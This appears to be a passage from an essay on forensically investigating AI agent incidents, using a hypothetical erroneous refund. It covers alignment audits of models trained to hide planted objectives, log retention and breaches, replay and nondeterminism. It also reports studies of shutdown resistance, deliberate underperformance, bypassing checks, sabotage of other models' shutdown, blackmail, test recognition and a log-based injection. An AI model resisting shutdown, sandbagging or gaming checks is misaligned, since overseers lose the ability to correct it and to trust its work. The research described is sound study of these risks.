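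An investigator can sometimes get the model to produce the trigger. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An AI investigator had the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies, and the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic. After following this up, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the method used to plant it. None of the tools for reading activations helped with this behaviour, although it was hidden in the weights.

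After the incident, a forensic investigator has a considerable advantage over a pre-release auditor, who has to consider all possible triggers. The shop's investigator can concentrate on the text of one ticket, if the shop kept it.

### Recovering a model from memory

All these methods need a copy of the model. *AI Psychiatry* (2024) dealt with cases where the only copy was running on a device that investigators had seized. Its method starts with an image of the device's memory, including that of its graphics chip. It finds the structures in which common AI software stores a model, uses them to locate the weights, and rebuilds the model on the investigator's computer for testing.

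This was useful for models that kept learning after their owners installed them, because the version on the device might exist nowhere else. It would not help the shop, whose servers never held the weights. It could still help if someone had run a downloaded model on a computer that was later seized, or had altered the model in a robot or vehicle.

### Tests with planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well these methods work by hiding a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. They taught it about these errors with invented documents and trained it not to reveal its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

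Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while a fourth that could only send the model messages failed. This doesn't show that looking inside the model made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data. One of their main tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features that researchers can try to label. *AI Safety at the Frontier* repeats a criticism that this tool served largely to find incriminating training documents. A provider whose training data contained nothing so explicit would be in a weaker position to investigate.

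Later versions replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* gave an agent the same challenge in 2025, and the agent uncovered the hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested agents that had no access to the training data. Those with descriptions of activations could find the root cause, while those with sparse autoencoders or only ordinary access failed. This result answers the criticism fairly well, at least for one model with one planted objective.

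AuditBench is broader and covers 14 behaviours, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four models. They trained half of the 56 models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. In an accompanying post, they report that the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this second training and about 2% after the stronger form of it.

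An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and any correct one counted as a success.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply | No | 51.6% |
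| Changing activations to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second model generated a wide range of prompts for the tool. Without the second model, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

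The honesty tool did badly because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. They would be dangerous in a real inquiry, where nobody has a list of planted faults to check them against. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

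These results weaken the view that investigators must look inside the model, but they don't refute it. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the evidence. The task also differs from forensics because an AuditBench agent succeeds by naming a behaviour, whereas the shop already knows the behaviour and needs its cause. Better prompting could show that a model favours upset customers without showing which part of its training was responsible.

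### Settling for a partial explanation

Some researchers once hoped to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable parts and showing how they work together. Lindsey reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted from that aim to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

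This is discouraging for anyone who expects a full mechanical account of the refund, but it is not a reason to avoid using internals for narrower questions. Lindsey gives the growing need for forensic investigation as one reason for the change. Anthropic's inquiries into its cybersecurity incidents often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation influenced it. The company already runs production monitors that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

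The interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up too early on neurons, the individual units inside a network, because many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls his larger argument a working hypothesis. If he is right, investigators will have much better material to work with, but they will still need to show how a great many neurons combined to produce a single action, such as a refund.

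For now, findings from inside the model are most useful as leads to be checked by other means. If the provider found signs of "approval" before the refund call, it could search the ticket for a false claim of approval, and remove the signal to see whether the refund became less likely. Both checks require the full context window, which the provider could get only if the shop had saved it and was willing to share it.

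## The view that less should be recorded

There are good reasons for the shop not to have saved the context window. The customer may have explained in her ticket that she was in hospital when the courier called, and the context window would combine that with her address, her earlier complaints and the shop's internal rules on refunds. Other applications receive far more sensitive text. Patients describe symptoms to chatbots, lawyers paste in drafts, and engineers paste in code for unannounced products. The law may not protect such text. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence.

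People who want less recording therefore see a missing prompt as a protection, even though its absence can hinder an investigation. An archive of prompts attracts thieves, and a court can order a company to hand it over. Not keeping the prompts avoids both risks. In 2016 the security writer Bruce Schneier made the general argument that data is a toxic asset, which companies should get rid of once they no longer need it. The same year, the company behind the messaging app Signal disclosed that a US grand jury had subpoenaed it for information about two phone numbers. It could supply only the time one of them had registered and the date it had last connected, because it kept almost nothing else. An AI provider can't quite match this, since its model has to process a prompt to answer it, but the provider can delete the prompt afterwards.

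### Data minimisation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives this idea legal force. Its principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. Its principle of storage limitation requires organisations to delete or anonymise the data once they no longer need it for that purpose. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

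The shop can keep the ticket because it needs it to handle the complaint. A second copy in the agent's log needs its own reason, and the chance that it might be useful one day is not enough. Investigating faulty payments is a better reason, and under the GDPR's preamble, network and information security is a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The shop could probably justify keeping full context windows for a month or two to check refunds. It would struggle to justify five years, especially if tickets mention illnesses, because stricter rules apply to health data. Customers can also ask the shop to give them a copy of their data or erase it, and every extra copy makes those requests more work.

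### Thefts of agent records in autumn 2026

Warp makes a programming environment in which developers direct AI agents. On 23 October 2026, it learned that attackers had exploited one of its suppliers. The attack exposed agents' logs and data about how people used the product. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026) reports a statement by Zach Lloyd, Warp's founder and chief executive, that the company detected the operation within hours and that "roughly 1% of Warp users may have been impacted". A Russian news report, Antipov's *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (2026), puts that at about 8,000 people. The case is good evidence that agent records can leak, but the harm is hard to judge because Warp did not say whether the logs contained source code, prompts or credentials.

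Users may also misunderstand what they have switched off. Antipov points out that Warp's customers can turn off analytics, but conversations and agent runs in the cloud still need stored records. Warp keeps transcripts and attachments so that users can inspect past runs. Business customers can host that storage themselves, but they must configure it for each type of data, and Warp stores anything they overlook.

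The theft at Cursor, another maker of AI coding tools, did more visible damage. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how it spread:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for others, a key to a store of agent traces. Cursor had permission to use these for training.
2. An attacker obtained the key and copied the traces.
3. A small number of them contained credentials that nobody had redacted.
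4. Those credentials opened other tools that Cursor used, where the attacker found archived source code, support emails and more credentials.
5. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received one in about 11 hours.

Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the store. Users who had turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode lost no prompts or code, as advocates of less recording would have predicted.

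Other Fireworks customers also lost data. Attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes note-taking and document software. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that most of the transcripts were unattributable, which protects the people who wrote them but presumably makes it hard to warn them. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker also read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. David advises companies to send suppliers as little data as possible and to restrict what each key can open and from where.

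These thefts are a better argument against keeping old archives and sharing keys widely than against recording in general. Most of Cursor's traces dated from 2025, and the company kept them for historical analysis, not to investigate incidents. If it had deleted traces after 90 days, most would probably have been gone before the attacker arrived.

A log can also be dangerous to open, because attackers can write part of it. In one test, Mandiant's testers typed malicious web code into a client's chatbot. The chatbot made the code harmless in its normal reply, but the application log kept the original. When the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the log, it loaded that entry into an automated browser, and the testers gained access to other cloud resources that the application used. The shop's log would also contain whatever its customers typed, but the shop could treat every entry as untrusted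 text when displaying it. It would give up much less by doing that than by keeping no log.

### The New York Times preservation order

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles, and argued that people who used it to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

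OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and much of the use of OpenAI's models through other companies' software, but not customers with zero data retention. The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and the court approved this on 9 October. OpenAI could delete new chats again from 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from accounts that the news organisations had flagged.

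The next dispute was about who could read the older logs. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, because more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein upheld this in January 2026. The judges thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the logs protected users well enough.

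This supports the case for recording less, because people with no part in the lawsuit lost control of chats they thought they had deleted. But the news organisations also had a good reason to want the logs kept, since without them neither side could have measured how often ChatGPT copied articles for real users. A customer whom the shop's agent treated badly might also need its logs to show what it did.

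### What Anthropic's engineers could not read

Privacy controls can hold up an investigation even when the company still has the text. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, blames three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models:

- A routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs.
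- A misconfiguration made some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A change to the code that chooses the next token exposed a hidden bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

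Anthropic says its privacy rules were one reason the faults were hard to diagnose. The rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback, so engineers could not examine the bad replies they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. Diagnosis was also harder because Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, and because the faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made users' reports look inconsistent.

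Anthropic chose to develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on its live systems and build better tools for investigating feedback. It did not propose letting engineers read conversations more freely. This approach is reasonable for faults that affect thousands of people, because a good test can reproduce them without anyone's private text. It would help the shop much less, because the shop needs to explain a single refund.

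### The legal duty to keep logs

The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires some organisations to keep logs. The duty applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, and three articles divide it up:

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
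| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Six months is the minimum retention period, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Other laws can change it, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law. The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 gives a detailed list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result.

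These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The support agent would probably not be high-risk, because handling refunds is not on the list. If the shop also let an agent decide which customers could pay in instalments, that agent would probably be high-risk, because it would be assessing their credit. Even then, Article 12 requires a record of events and does not expressly require the full prompt. A shop could conceivably meet the duty with something like its nine-line refund log, plus a few entries about risks and changes, and still be unable to explain a decision. The Act and the GDPR therefore conflict less than they seem to, because an organisation can keep a record of events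 for six months without keeping everything its customers wrote.

### Four compromises, tried on the refund

#### Redaction at capture

Before saving a transcript, software can replace card numbers, passwords and likely names with labels. Warp describes its redaction of secrets in AI interactions as unconditional. But any filter can miss things. If 100 of the shop's 5,000 daily tickets contained a password or card number and the filter caught 99% of them, one would still enter the log every day. At Cursor, the attacker got into other systems using a small number of credentials that the filter had missed.

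Redaction can also remove evidence. Suppose the courier's record listed J. Patel as the person who signed for the coffee machine, but the log shows only "[NAME]". Unless the courier still has the original, the investigator can't tell whether the customer or a stranger signed. If it was a stranger, the model had a fairly good reason to believe the complaint. A filter might also misclassify an encoded instruction on the policy page as a password and remove the only trace of an injection.

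#### Short retention with a hold

The shop could save everything for a short time and stop deleting records when somebody reports an incident. If it kept runs for 14 days, it would have about 70,000 at any time, compared with 1.8 million if it kept them for a year, so a thief would get far less. But the accountants noticed the refund after three weeks, and by then nobody could establish whether the model had received an injected instruction or a corrupted page. If the shop had kept runs for 30 days, they would have had nine days to stop the deletion.

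They would also have to decide how much to hold. If they saved only the suspicious run, they could not check later whether the agent had refused other customers who sent similar messages. Saving everything would create the archive they had tried to avoid, as the court order did for OpenAI. A sensible hold would cover the suspicious run and a random sample of others from the same week. The shop could also delete records sooner if the accounts department checked every evening for unapproved refunds.

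#### Encryption under separate keys

Public-key encryption uses one key to lock a file and another to unlock it. The shop could put the locking key on its logging server and give the unlocking key to its lawyers. The server could then save transcripts that neither it nor a thief who copied them could read. Ordinary disk encryption protects less, because the storage system unlocks files for anybody with a valid credential, which Cursor's attacker had. Even separate keys might not have helped Cursor, since a supplier that trains models on traces has to be able to read them.

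If the lawyers cooperate, the investigator can still learn everything about the refund that the full text would have shown. Finding out how many other tickets contained the same instruction is much harder, because ordinary search does not work on encrypted text. The lawyers would have to unlock thousands of other customers' conversations or leave the question unanswered. A court could also order them to use the key, so this method protects customers' conversations from theft but not from disclosure in a lawsuit.

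#### Storing hashes

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a text. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, however long the text is. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can work out a long, unpredictable text from its hash. If the shop had saved a hash of the context window, it could rebuild the window from other records, hash it and compare the two hashes. A match would show that the words were the same, whereas a matching token count would not.

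If the hashes differed, the investigator would not know which part of the text had changed. The shop would do better to save a hash for each part, which might give results like these:

| Part of the context window | Compared with | Match? | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The saved versions | Yes | The exact wording of the rule on delivered orders |
| Ticket | The ticket database | Yes | Any instruction hidden in the ticket is still there to find |
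| Order lookup | The same lookup today | No | The model received a different result |
| Page on lost parcels | Every saved revision | No | The model received text that no saved revision contains |

The last result could mean somebody had tampered with the page, or only that the retrieval software had shortened it. The investigator could no longer find out what the missing text said, so could not tell whether it would have led the model to pay.

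Hashes are also poor at hiding short, predictable text. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tested a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds. The shop can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, if it stores the key separately from the hashes.

A business like the shop would probably do best to keep the full text under a separate key for about 30 days, and to keep the hashes and the ordinary log for longer.

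## Whether an incident can be run again

If the shop has kept the full context window, it can give the same text to the same model and see whether the model calls the refund tool again. This is called replay, and it can prove an explanation wrong. Suppose the ticket includes a claim that a manager has already approved the refund, and the investigator suspects that this claim led the agent to pay. If so, deleting the claim should make refunds rarer. If the agent pays just as often without it, the investigator has to look for another cause.

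To avoid losing $240 on every attempt, the shop needs a dummy refund tool that records the call and moves no money. The other tools should return whatever they returned during the incident. Even then, the agent may do something different, because the shop controls only some of the conditions that can affect a replay. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that replay may depend on the model version, the settings, the random seed, the document store, the state of the tools and how the provider routed the request.

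### Chance and rounding

Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so if a refund call has a probability of 6%, the agent will do something else in about 94 runs out of 100. The random numbers come from a formula that begins with a value called the seed, so anyone who saved the seed can generate the same numbers again. Developers can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

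Output usually isn't repeatable even at temperature zero, though it should be. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large downloadable model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

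The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again have no effect. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round this to 1,010. Such a small difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different text, and the answers diverge.

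Thinking Machines Lab showed that a server returns exactly the same numbers when it processes exactly the same set of requests. So the main reason the order varies is not, as many people thought, that AI chips do thousands of calculations at once and finish them unpredictably. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which depend on how busy the server is. The refund could therefore have depended on how many other people were using the model at 14:02, which the shop cannot find out.

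*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the chips a model runs on can also change its output, even with random sampling switched off. Models that reason before answering are especially sensitive, because a tiny difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which a model's accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

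Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the affected calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement.

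Others have since reduced the slowdown caused by making output repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Users can also set a seed for each request, which makes even random sampling repeatable. However, *LLM-42* (2026) found that on a busy server, a single request for repeatable output could cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. It proposes letting the server work normally, then checking the output of only those requests that need to be repeatable and redoing it if necessary.

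Anyone who runs a downloadable model can therefore already get repeatable output if they accept slower answers. Customers of the large providers generally don't seem to have that option. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described repeatable output as largely confined to debugging and verification, and in October *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) still warned that repeated calls may give different results under settings meant to prevent this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem. That seems right, but a provider has little reason to slow down its service until enough customers ask for repeatable output.

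### Updates, edits and withdrawn models

Better arithmetic doesn't help if the model has changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may silently update or retire a model before the investigation, and the shop's log records only the model's general name, "large", not its version. The problem is worse if the model has been withdrawn. When investigators examined the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had encrypted the research model responsible.

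Customers can sometimes detect a change in the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compared a model's outputs to tell whether the provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version. The shop could similarly send the model a few fixed prompts every week and save the answers. Since answers vary even when the model stays the same, it would have to send each prompt many times and look for a change in the pattern of answers. This check would warn the shop that a replay might be testing a different model, but it could not restore the old one.

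The agent's surroundings also change. An editor has revised the page on lost parcels twice, and the courier's website may have a new layout. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), an essay on investigating models after an incident, a replay requires at least the transcript and a copy of the files the agent could reach. The essay suggests that another language model could simulate replies from outside services that nobody can restore.

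Simulated replies may be necessary even if the shop saved everything, because the agent can act differently in a replay. If it asks the courier for a photograph of the delivery, there is no recorded answer. An invented photograph showing the parcel on the right doorstep could easily decide the outcome, so the investigator should count such runs separately. It is simpler to begin the replay just before the refund call, with all the earlier text fixed, and look only at the next step. This requires no invented replies, but it can't show how likely the agent was to reach that point.

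### How many reruns are enough

For most purposes, the investigator doesn't need an exact repeat. It makes no difference to the shop whether the agent's note begins with "Hi" or "Hello". *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* says that variation in business software matters only if it changes something the process depends on. The process here depends on whether the agent calls the refund tool, and the investigator can estimate how often it does.

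Suppose the refund doesn't recur in 300 runs. If its true rate were p, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound. For 30 runs without the refund, the upper bound would be about 10%, which is too high to declare an agent safe.

By the same arithmetic, the investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour at least once. The shop could afford this. The refund run had 12,171 input tokens, so 3,000 runs would use about 37 million and cost about $110 at an assumed price of $3 per million. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face produced transcripts millions of tokens long. Processing a two-million-token transcript 3,000 times would cost at least $18,000 at the same price.

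For long runs, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using a binary search to choose the points from which to restart the agent. If a run had 40 steps and the agent nearly always misbehaved when restarted after step 20, the investigator would look for the cause in the first 20 steps. If it rarely misbehaved, something after step 20 probably mattered more.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the provider updated the model partway through the runs, the investigator would be averaging results from two different agents.

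### Testing the suspect sentence

Suppose the investigator runs the ticket 200 times with the sentence about the manager and 200 times without it. The agent issues 12 refunds (6%) with the sentence and one (0.5%) without it.

The investigator wants to know how likely it is that this particular refund needed the sentence. Imagine 1,000 runs with the sentence, of which 60 end in a refund. Without it, five of the 1,000 would have ended in a refund anyway. If the sentence never prevents a refund, those five are among the 60, and the other 55 happened only because the sentence was there. This share is the excess fraction:

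```
excess fraction  =  (0.06 − 0.005) / 0.06  ≈  0.92
```

The result is the probability that the sentence was necessary for the refund, under four assumptions:

- The reruns match the original conditions, so that the real refund is like one picked at random from the refunds in the test.
- Removing the sentence changes nothing else that matters. If the ticket also becomes much shorter or no longer makes sense, the agent may be reacting to that.
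- The sentence never prevents a refund that the agent would otherwise have issued. A clumsy claim of approval might sometimes make the model suspicious. In that case, the true probability is at least 92% and could be higher.
- The measured rates are close to the true ones.

The last assumption is the weakest here, because the lower rate depends on a single refund. If the sentence made no difference, a gap this wide would appear in only about three in 1,000 experiments, so the sentence very probably mattered. But a rough 95% interval for the excess fraction runs from about 40% to 99%. With 2,000 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 84% to 96%.

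Excess fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, so 92% isn't the customer's share of the blame. If the investigator added an approval check to the refund tool and ran the test again, there would be no refunds, and the excess fraction for the missing check would be 100%. The sentence and the missing check could both be necessary for the refund. Chance also played a part, since the agent refused to pay in 94% of the runs that included the sentence.

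### Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments

Researchers have used the same method to study a more alarming behaviour, resistance to shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model was working through maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. It may have been trying to preserve itself, or it may not have known which instruction took priority, since its user had told it to finish the problems.

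The two explanations make different predictions. Clearer instructions should remove the resistance if the model was confused, whereas a threat to the model itself should increase it if the model was protecting itself. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested both predictions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
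|---|---|
| Original instructions, with no advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown might come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with notice that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The 7% sounds worse than it was because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to save answers or submit them early. The researchers also read Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it had the warning but didn't comply, and found that Gemini always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. They then gave the clarified instructions to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and saw no resistance in 500 runs.

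This is good evidence that the conflict between instructions caused most of what Gemini did in this setting. It doesn't prove that the models never resist, because no failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The researchers also accept that resistance might return in a modified setting.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It reports that the wording of the instruction mattered, and that models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers would normally put their most important rules. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording reduced resistance in most cases but increased Grok 4's from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording and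 confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so confusion remains a much better explanation for Gemini's resistance than for Grok 4's.

A reader of the Google DeepMind study and one of its authors also disagreed about what the clarified instructions proved. The reader objected that the model may well have worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, but given more weight to an explicit order. In that case, the order would prevent this behaviour but not the next harmful shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. The author replied that the results could be explained by a model that follows instructions and avoids a shutdown only because it would interrupt the task. The author did not rule out a general tendency towards self-preservation, but no longer saw this setting as evidence of one. Both explanations fit the numbers in the table. The experiment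 identifies a change that stops the behaviour, which is what an engineer needs, but the change could have the same effect under several different motives.

### Why one edit can mislead

Some causes show up only when several things are changed together. In *Why Did My Model Do That*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the review's contents with something mundane, it never added one. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and the researchers had to remove several concerns together to reach about 3%.

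Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59% when other reasons for concern were present. After the researchers removed several of those reasons, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have wrongly concluded that the country mattered little. The model's own explanations were also a poor guide, because the ethical content had the largest effect but was not the reason the model gave most often.

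In another experiment, o3 deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test whose documentation said that a model with a high score would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. Singh and colleagues found two sets of small edits that stopped the behaviour and concluded that o3 had misunderstood what the user wanted. In the discussion under *Why did my model do that*, a researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that some combination of edits can nearly always make misbehaviour disappear.

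The critic supported this with results from 200 runs of each version. Even without the sentence that Singh and colleagues considered confusing, o3 underperformed in many versions when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but not when the consequences were unrelated. Singh and colleagues said that they regretted their wording and that confusion was consistent with the evidence but far from established. The critic made the stronger case, because showing that a behaviour can disappear is weak evidence if an investigator can keep trying edits until one works.

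A better test is to predict how the behaviour should change. *Model Incrimination* uses the model's reasoning to suggest explanations and then looks for independent experiments that agree. In one case, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also describes, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software. Existing errors blocked its work, and in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing them. If the model was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors.

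Investigators should also be cautious about applying a finding from one setting to another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team almost eliminated sabotage by removing language that stressed the model's goals. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had used no such language, and the models they tested still sabotaged the shutdown of other models.

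These experiments can now be automated. *Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in transcripts and tests 5 to 15 edits for each case, with 30 responses per prompt. Samples that small can reveal large effects but not rare ones. AI agents that tried to predict the effect of an edit did no better with tools for reading the model's activations than with the transcript alone. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful in harder cases. But investigators who can run an edit should do so before relying on activation readings to identify a cause.

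### If the model suspects a test

A model might behave differently in a rerun if its input suggests that it is being tested. An exact replay largely avoids this problem because the model receives only text, and text identical to that from the day of the refund can't reveal that this is a rerun. The clues come from whatever the investigator changes, such as a dummy tool that returns the same receipt number every time or a simulated courier who is more helpful than a real one would be.

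The effect of suspicion on a model's behaviour is hard to predict. A cautious model might refuse a refund that it would have paid in a real case, so the reruns would understate the risk. But a model might also act less cautiously if it treats the situation as unreal. In the shutdown study, Google DeepMind found that in 33% of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The share rose to 89% among the failures that came after an advance warning, which were fewer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often correctly identified a test of its alignment and still chose the misaligned action.

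Singh and colleagues checked for this in their email experiment and found that the model behaved almost the same whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. This is only mildly reassuring because, as a reader pointed out, the model may have suspected a test every time and mentioned it only occasionally. Gurnee and colleagues found that blackmail became more common after they suppressed a model's internal signs of recognising a test, which is a good reason not to rely on what the model writes.

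The shop's investigator could at least check whether even an irrelevant edit to the ticket changes the refund rate. She could change the customer's surname, for example, and run the ticket another 200 times. If the rate stayed near 6%, the drop after removing the suspect sentence would be more convincing evidence that the sentence mattered. If it fell to 1%, the agent would be reacting to something she hadn't understood.

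### What would settle the matter

It is still unclear how often investigators can usefully replay a real incident, because companies seldom save everything a replay requires and rarely publish the results. A provider could start by offering pinned versions, which are dated models it promises not to change, and keeping them available to investigators after it stops selling them. The customer would have to save the environment, including the contents of the context window, the settings, any random seed, the tools' outputs and a copy of the files the agent could reach.

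The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to have similar access. They would be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and have complete transcripts or environments.

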